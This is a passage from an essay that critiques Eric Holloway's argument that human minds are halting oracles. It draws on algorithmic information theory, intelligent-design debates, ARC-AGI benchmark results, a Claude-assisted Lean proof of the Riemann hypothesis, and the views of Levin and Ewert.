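English, who criticised the published proof, had already written a series on *Evolutionary Informatics*, a book by Marks, Dembski and Ewert. One instalment is titled "Non-conservation of algorithmic specified complexity". *Tom English: Review of Evolutionary Informatics*, a thread on Peaceful Science, quotes his complaint that the book develops a mathematical analysis of apples and applies it to oranges. He asked for a demonstration that its assumptions also hold for oranges. Holloway needs to give the same kind of demonstration for human minds, since nobody has shown that the targets people hit are independent of what they have taken in.

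Felsenstein argued at The Panda's Thumb that ASC's conservation proofs apply a function to a single genotype, whereas selection needs a population in which fitter genotypes leave more offspring. Even the 100-bit genome had to compete with its mutated copy. A defender of conservation could treat the whole population and its environment as the input, but that input would already include the environment's information.

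He also found it unclear whether the short program in the definition should print the genome or a description of the whole organism. Finally, he argued that ASC rises as descriptions get simpler. If ASC were hard to increase, evolution would have trouble producing simplicity, but few people had asked for an explanation of how simplicity evolves.

### Holloway and Dembski's critics

Holloway wrote in *An Artificial Controversy* that he had questioned Shallit, English, Felsenstein and Swamidass without finding "a precise reason why they think Dembski is wrong". Felsenstein replied in 2018 with a list of reasons at The Panda's Thumb. The list includes Elsberry and Shallit's objection that Dembski's targets are not independent, and similar work by Erik Tellgren.

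Felsenstein's own objection, from 2007, is that Dembski's proof changes the specification from one generation to the next. In the 100-bit example, the useful question is whether a genome that matches the environment badly can come to match it well. A proof that changes the specification could describe the starting genome as one that will match after 450 rounds of selection. The starting genome then meets its specification as fully as the final genome meets its own, so by that measure nothing has increased, even though the match with the environment has improved.

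According to Felsenstein, after 2005 Dembski counted something as CSI only if natural evolutionary forces could not produce it. So anyone who wants to call a feature CSI must first show that evolution could not have produced it, which is what CSI was supposed to establish.

In 2009, Dembski and Marks took another approach with active information, which measures in bits how much a search improves on blind guessing. A blind guess at the 100-bit environment succeeds once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, and selection almost certainly succeeds, so the active information is about 100 bits. Dembski and Marks argued that the pattern of fitnesses must already contain this information. Felsenstein answered that this is no longer an argument that evolution cannot raise fitness, only that a designer must have made it possible. By the same reasoning, an AI program can succeed if it gets useful feedback. The argument gives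 no reason to think that people have to provide that feedback each time.

Felsenstein had a similar exchange with Holloway in 2011, after Holloway claimed at Uncommon Descent, a pro-ID blog, that Dembski's critics accepted Dembski's use of the no free lunch theorem. This theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, states that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Felsenstein pointed to numerous published rebuttals, and Holloway replied that most mutations are harmful. Selection can still work when most mutations are harmful, because it discards the harmful ones. When the 100-bit genome has 90 bits right, for example, nine out of ten flips make it worse, but selection still completes the match.

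The theorem is no better as an argument against AI. Most of the problems it averages over have no structure for any method to exploit, but the actual world has such structure. If the theorem ruled out successful search in the actual world, machine learning would not work.

In *Eric Holloway Needs Help Again*, a 2019 post at the Panda's Thumb, Felsenstein responded to Holloway's remark that ID seemed to have won the debate in his personal interactions. Holloway had linked to an account of his conversations with atheists and agnostics, many of whom agreed that evolution cannot explain consciousness. Felsenstein asked whether Holloway had given up the argument from ASC, and complained that he had never explained how ASC bears on fitness or refutes ordinary calculations in population genetics.

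Holloway complained that critics agreed with Dembski on the topics they knew best, citing Shallit, who had considered an idea close to ASC. But one can accept a way of measuring patterns and still reject what someone infers from it, and Shallit's objection to Dembski's targets was itself mathematical.

### Does the connection with intelligent design matter?

Holloway's background in ID doesn't refute his argument, and Levin's theorem is true whoever cites it. The history of the term "specified complexity" doesn't support his argument either. In *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, Dembski defends the concept by noting that the biologist Leslie Orgel introduced the term in 1973 and that Francis Crick had used a less developed version earlier. Felsenstein points out that Orgel used complexity to distinguish organisms from simple crystals with repeating structure. ASC, however, gives 90 bits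 to a run of 100 heads, which is as repetitive as any crystal.

Some of Holloway's critics share his religious beliefs and reject his mathematics without accepting materialism. Swamidass wrote in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* that God "designed us all", but compared the information arguments for intelligent design to proving this from 1 + 1 = 3. Another Christian scientist in the thread believed that God designed the universe and sustains its order, but called the information theory "window dressing" on a philosophical argument.

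Holloway takes from intelligent design the idea that intelligence is a cause separate from chance and necessity. Devine, in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, objects that Dembski's procedure eliminates natural explanations before it eliminates chance, although a pattern too regular for chance may well have a natural explanation. Similarly, a person's invention is far too orderly to be the result of coin flips, but computation and everything the inventor had learned remain possible explanations.

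Even a completely successful intelligent design argument would not show that human thinking is something other than computation. If biologists found a feature that unguided evolution could not have produced, they could infer a designer, but they would still not know whether the designer's thinking was a computation. Holloway needs evidence that human thinking is not a computation. The claim that only intelligence creates information does not provide this evidence, because someone who believes that minds are programs will say that some computations are intelligent.

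## Whether anyone could test that the mind is a halting oracle

A halting oracle would break Levin's conservation law, under which computation and chance cannot add information about an independent target. Suppose someone gives the oracle the number one million and asks which programs of up to a million bits ever stop. The number takes about 20 bits to write, but the list of answers contains about a million bits of information, so a short program given only the number cannot print the list. A larger program with the answers built in could print this list, but it would fail for some larger number, and only an oracle could print the list for every number.

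Whether people can do anything comparable to a halting oracle is a question of fact, but Holloway answered it partly by definition in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*. He defined intelligence as whatever can create complex specified information (CSI), Dembski's marker of design, from scratch, which automatically makes intelligence a halting oracle. Swamidass asked what evidence Holloway had that humans possess any intelligence in this sense.

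### What Turing's proof rules out

Swamidass also argued that there was nothing to look for, because Turing's proof makes a halting oracle logically impossible. He thought the contradiction in the proof would arise even if the oracle were a person, and that only an omniscient being could avoid it. Holloway replied that Turing had ruled out only oracles that are programs. Ruling out all oracles requires a further assumption, which Holloway named the Total Turing Premise: "Turing machines exhaust the set of all possible processes". He offered to concede that intelligent design is false if anyone proved this premise.

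Holloway is right about the proof. The program G works by running the halting checker on G's own code, so the checker has to be something a program can contain. If the checker is a person, G is no longer an ordinary program but a computer connected to a person, and a halting oracle only has to answer for ordinary programs. The proof then shows only that nobody can correctly announce what a machine will do if the machine always does the opposite of the announcement.

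However, he gave a poor reason for rejecting the premise. He argued that mutual information exists, but a photocopier creates mutual information too. In *Eric Holloway*, the thread about his compression experiments, he pointed out that Selmer Bringsjord and Jack Copeland study hypercomputation, or hypothetical processes that compute more than a Turing machine can. Their work shows that the question is respectable, but it is not evidence that the human mind is such a process.

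Swamidass made a better argument by describing a task that people cannot do. He proposed a program that loops forever if a very large logical formula has a solution and stops if it has none. With 300 true-or-false variables there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and for a hard enough formula no person could say whether the program stops, though a complete oracle could. Holloway also argued that programmers reliably write code that halts. Swamidass replied that they often fail, and that they design their programs to guard against failure. Programmers also choose what to write, and writing a program whose loops all count down to zero is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary program stops. Some programming languages accept only programs that provably stop.

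### Partial oracles and the search for software

Holloway answers such examples by saying that people need only be partial oracles. In his 2018 article for Mind Matters, he argues that if you remove one question, or infinitely many, from those a complete oracle can answer, the remaining set can still be undecidable. A being that fails on some halting questions may therefore outperform every program on the rest. Swamidass objected that the theorems make no exception for incomplete oracles. Holloway replied that even a limited oracle could compute Kolmogorov complexity for any string and so break the conservation law.

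Some partial oracles could create a significant amount of information, but others could not. Logicians have constructed undecidable sets of halting questions, called K-trivial sets, for which describing the first n answers takes hardly more bits than describing the number n itself. An oracle for such a set would do something no program can and still create almost no information. Holloway therefore needs a particular kind of partial oracle, and he has not said which questions it answers.

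This omission makes the claim very hard to test. A single question that people cannot answer is enough to refute the claim that they are complete oracles. But if they are partial oracles, every question they fail can be counted as one that Holloway removed.

Holloway's example of a detectable effect is the lazy inventor's search for software called "Facegramizon". He says a computer can complete the search without an oracle, but only very slowly. The effect to look for is therefore speed, and he proposes to detect the oracle by inference to the best explanation.

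Speed has other explanations. A searcher who tries likely candidates first will also succeed early, and language models, which are programs, now write working software in minutes. Discarding the programs that never stop would not help much, since a large share of all programs do stop. If a computer can check whether a program matches the inventor's description, a complete oracle could help far more by answering a series of questions. The inventor could first ask whether a search through all the programs that begin with 0 would ever find a match. If not, the first bit is 1, and the inventor can ask about the second bit next. About eight million questions would produce a one-megabyte program with no trial and error. Human programmers write drafts, run tests and fix bugs, as we would expect if they had no such oracle.

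In a later article for Mind Matters, Holloway removes speed from the comparison. He imagines an AI with unlimited memory and a device that freezes the rest of the world while it computes. The AI runs every program but can never determine whether the last one that will halt has done so, so the world stays frozen. But the AI only has to match a human decision, so it can stop at the first candidate that passes whatever test a person would apply. It gets stuck only if no program can apply that test, and Holloway has to prove that none can.

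### Can a finite record count as evidence?

Suppose a person correctly says which of 1,000 programs halt. Another program could give the same answers by reading them from a 1,000-bit table. The same is true of any finite record of answers, so no such record can rule out every program as the source.

A record of a person's answers to halting questions can rule out small programs. If the record shares a million bits with the true halting list, and the person started with none of them, then by Levin's law no program much shorter than a million bits produced it, except by luck. But the human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Even at one bit per synapse, a program that reproduced a brain might be 100 trillion bits long. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so to rule out programs of that size a person would have to give about 40,000 correct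 answers a second, without a break, for 80 years.

An examiner would also have to check the answers. The examiner can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but needs a proof to confirm that it never will. If the proof follows from accepted axioms, a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find it. The examiner can therefore confirm only answers that a program could have reached. If a person gave such answers instantly, years before anyone could check them, that would be very hard to explain, but Holloway doesn't claim that anyone has done this.

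Holloway can fairly reply that if no finite record counts against computationalism, then computationalism is not testable either. This is his complaint about the "algorithm of the gaps". In Mind Matters' *The Flawed Logic behind “Thinking” Computers, Part II*, he compares computationalists to someone who insists that a positive number solves 3 + x = 1 and asks critics to check every positive number before rejecting the claim. A mathematician can subtract 3 from both sides and get x = −2 without checking any of them. Holloway argues that critics of computationalism likewise need only identify something that algorithms cannot do and show that humans can do it.

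Turing's and Levin's results cover only the limits of algorithms, so Holloway still has to show that humans can exceed those limits. William Rapaport is therefore not evading the argument when he asks for a mathematical proof that some part of cognition is not computable. Querius, Holloway's pseudonymous correspondent in the article, also objected that AI researchers are looking for general learning methods inspired by the brain, much as birds inspired aeroplanes, rather than one more algorithm to fill each gap. The researchers' claim that a program of practical size and speed can do a given human task is testable, and for decades it often failed.

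### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Holloway proposed a practical test in a 2024 article for Mind Matters. It uses ARC-AGI puzzles, a type devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Holloway reported that humans solved about 85% of the puzzles and the best program solved 30%. He argued that one can model the solver as a halting oracle because each puzzle requires a new principle, and that consistent human success "strongly suggests" that the mind is not an algorithm. He added that it remained to be seen how well the results would hold up.

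In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on puzzles of the original kind. The organisers then introduced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in a game without stating the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness. If changing the harness can make this much difference, a low score is weak evidence of a limit on all possible programs.

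*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one successful system. For the grid puzzles, several copies of a language model write and test small programs that might express the rule. For the games, the model tries a few actions at a time and records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, without any training on the test games. This is a way of deriving new principles, and the system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. If consistent success indicated access to a halting oracle, this program would have access to one, which Turing proved impossible.

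The human lead in 2024 showed that people were better at finding rules than the programs of that time. It was not evidence of an oracle either, because the puzzles don't require solving the halting problem. A grid has at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, so the number of possible answers is finite. A solver can run each candidate rule on the examples for a limited time and drop any rule that takes too long.

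### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for Holloway's 2019 claim that no program can discover mathematical truths "outside the limits of its code". The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

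The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

The theorem also settles a halting question. A program can test whole numbers one by one and stop if it finds one that violates a certain inequality, which can happen only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The proof shows that this program never stops. Mathematicians had failed to prove this for more than 150 years, and a computer program helped to prove it, so solving a hard halting question is not a sign of a non-computational mind.

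Holloway could credit Alpöge with the decisive ideas, since Alpöge and Claude worked together. But Claude had already produced a result about prime numbers in August, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Anthropic presented this result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, but human mathematicians also extend the ideas of others, and Holloway counts their work as creation.

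He could also reply that the proof was within the limits of Claude's code and data all along. In Levin's sense, this may be true even though the proof is long, because "the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a systematic search" is a short but complete description of a proof. Alpöge's text is probably not the first proof in any simple order, and it must contain many arbitrary choices, but these can come from coin flips and need not carry information about an independent target.

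The conservation law therefore never barred a computer from finding the proof. The practical obstacle was time, because each additional bit of length doubles the number of candidate proofs. Levin's theorem does not conflict with events, but Holloway loses his best evidence. He had pointed to mathematics and software as things that people create and programs cannot. Programs now contribute to both, and if their work needs no oracle, similar human work does not show that people have one. No program can print the halting list for every number, but nobody has seen a person do that either.

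### Levin on human mathematicians

Levin draws the opposite conclusion about people from the same theorem. His *Forbidden Information* responds to Gödel, who believed mathematicians keep recognising new axioms in a way "that a machine cannot imitate".

Levin first points out that a task may be impossible for algorithms but easy with coin flips. No program without a source of randomness can produce, for every length, a string that nobody can compress to half its size, but coin flips do so almost every time. Gödel's theorem rules out a program that settles every question of arithmetic consistently, but leaves open whether some other method could. Levin proves that any complete and consistent set of answers shares unlimited information with one specific sequence, which he compares to a password. The chance that a program with coin flips will answer correctly for all n-bit inputs falls roughly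 in proportion to 1 in 2ⁿ. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, extend this result to other families of sequences, where even the opening stretch quickly becomes too hard to produce with any mixture of computation and chance.

These theorems cover people only if their thinking is such a mixture. Levin's Independence Postulate covers people either way. It limits how much information anything in the physical world can share with a mathematically defined sequence. Levin argues that science explains complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, using deterministic and random models, and that neither kind of model can increase information about a target. If a brain produced unlimited information of this sort, some elementary process would have to produce it too, and that process would have no further explanation. Holloway's oracle would be such a source. Levin admits that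 he cannot rule one out, and he calls the postulate unprovable, like the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat.

Levin notes that every sequence anyone ever sees is computable "just by being finite". This includes any record of human answers, which makes it hard to test whether the mind is a halting oracle. Levin's postulate, however, applies to finite sequences as well, so a single text with too much information about the halting list would refute it. But nobody has a general way to measure that information.

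### Ewert's algorithmic mind

Winston Ewert, who developed ASC with Dembski and Marks, shows that a supporter of intelligent design need not believe the mind is a halting oracle. In ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), he sets consciousness aside and models human problem-solving as a very sophisticated algorithm. He says he probably disagrees on this with many other contributors to *Minding the Brain*, the 2023 book in which he made the argument.

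Ewert agrees that people are partial halting detectors, but he says many programs are too, and that one can always extend such a program to recognise another pattern. He thinks his colleagues compare people with fairly simple algorithms, when the question is whether people exceed every possible algorithm. As evidence that they don't, he cites the busy beaver game, in which players look for the largest number that a program of a given length can describe. People have solved it for very short programs and then stalled, as an algorithm would at its limit.

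He still concludes that AI will never match human ability. His reason, given in Mind Matters' *Programmer*, an extract from his chapter, is that only a more powerful halting detector can produce an accurate one. He infers that people can build only lesser minds. He also argues that a chain of ever greater algorithms cannot go back forever, so the human mind must ultimately come from a non-computational intelligence. On this view, a program with human abilities already exists in human heads, and the obstacle to AGI is that people cannot build another.

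Turing's construction is a counterexample to Ewert's rule. Suppose a halting detector never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. A programmer can write a program that runs the detector on the program's own code and does the opposite of whatever the detector outputs. Any output would be wrong, so the detector never gives one, and the program waits forever. Adding the fact that this program never halts produces a new detector that is still never wrong and that handles a case the old one could not. Ewert asks how a builder could know that such an addition is correct. It is correct whenever the old detector is never wrong, and a short program can make the addition without checking anything.
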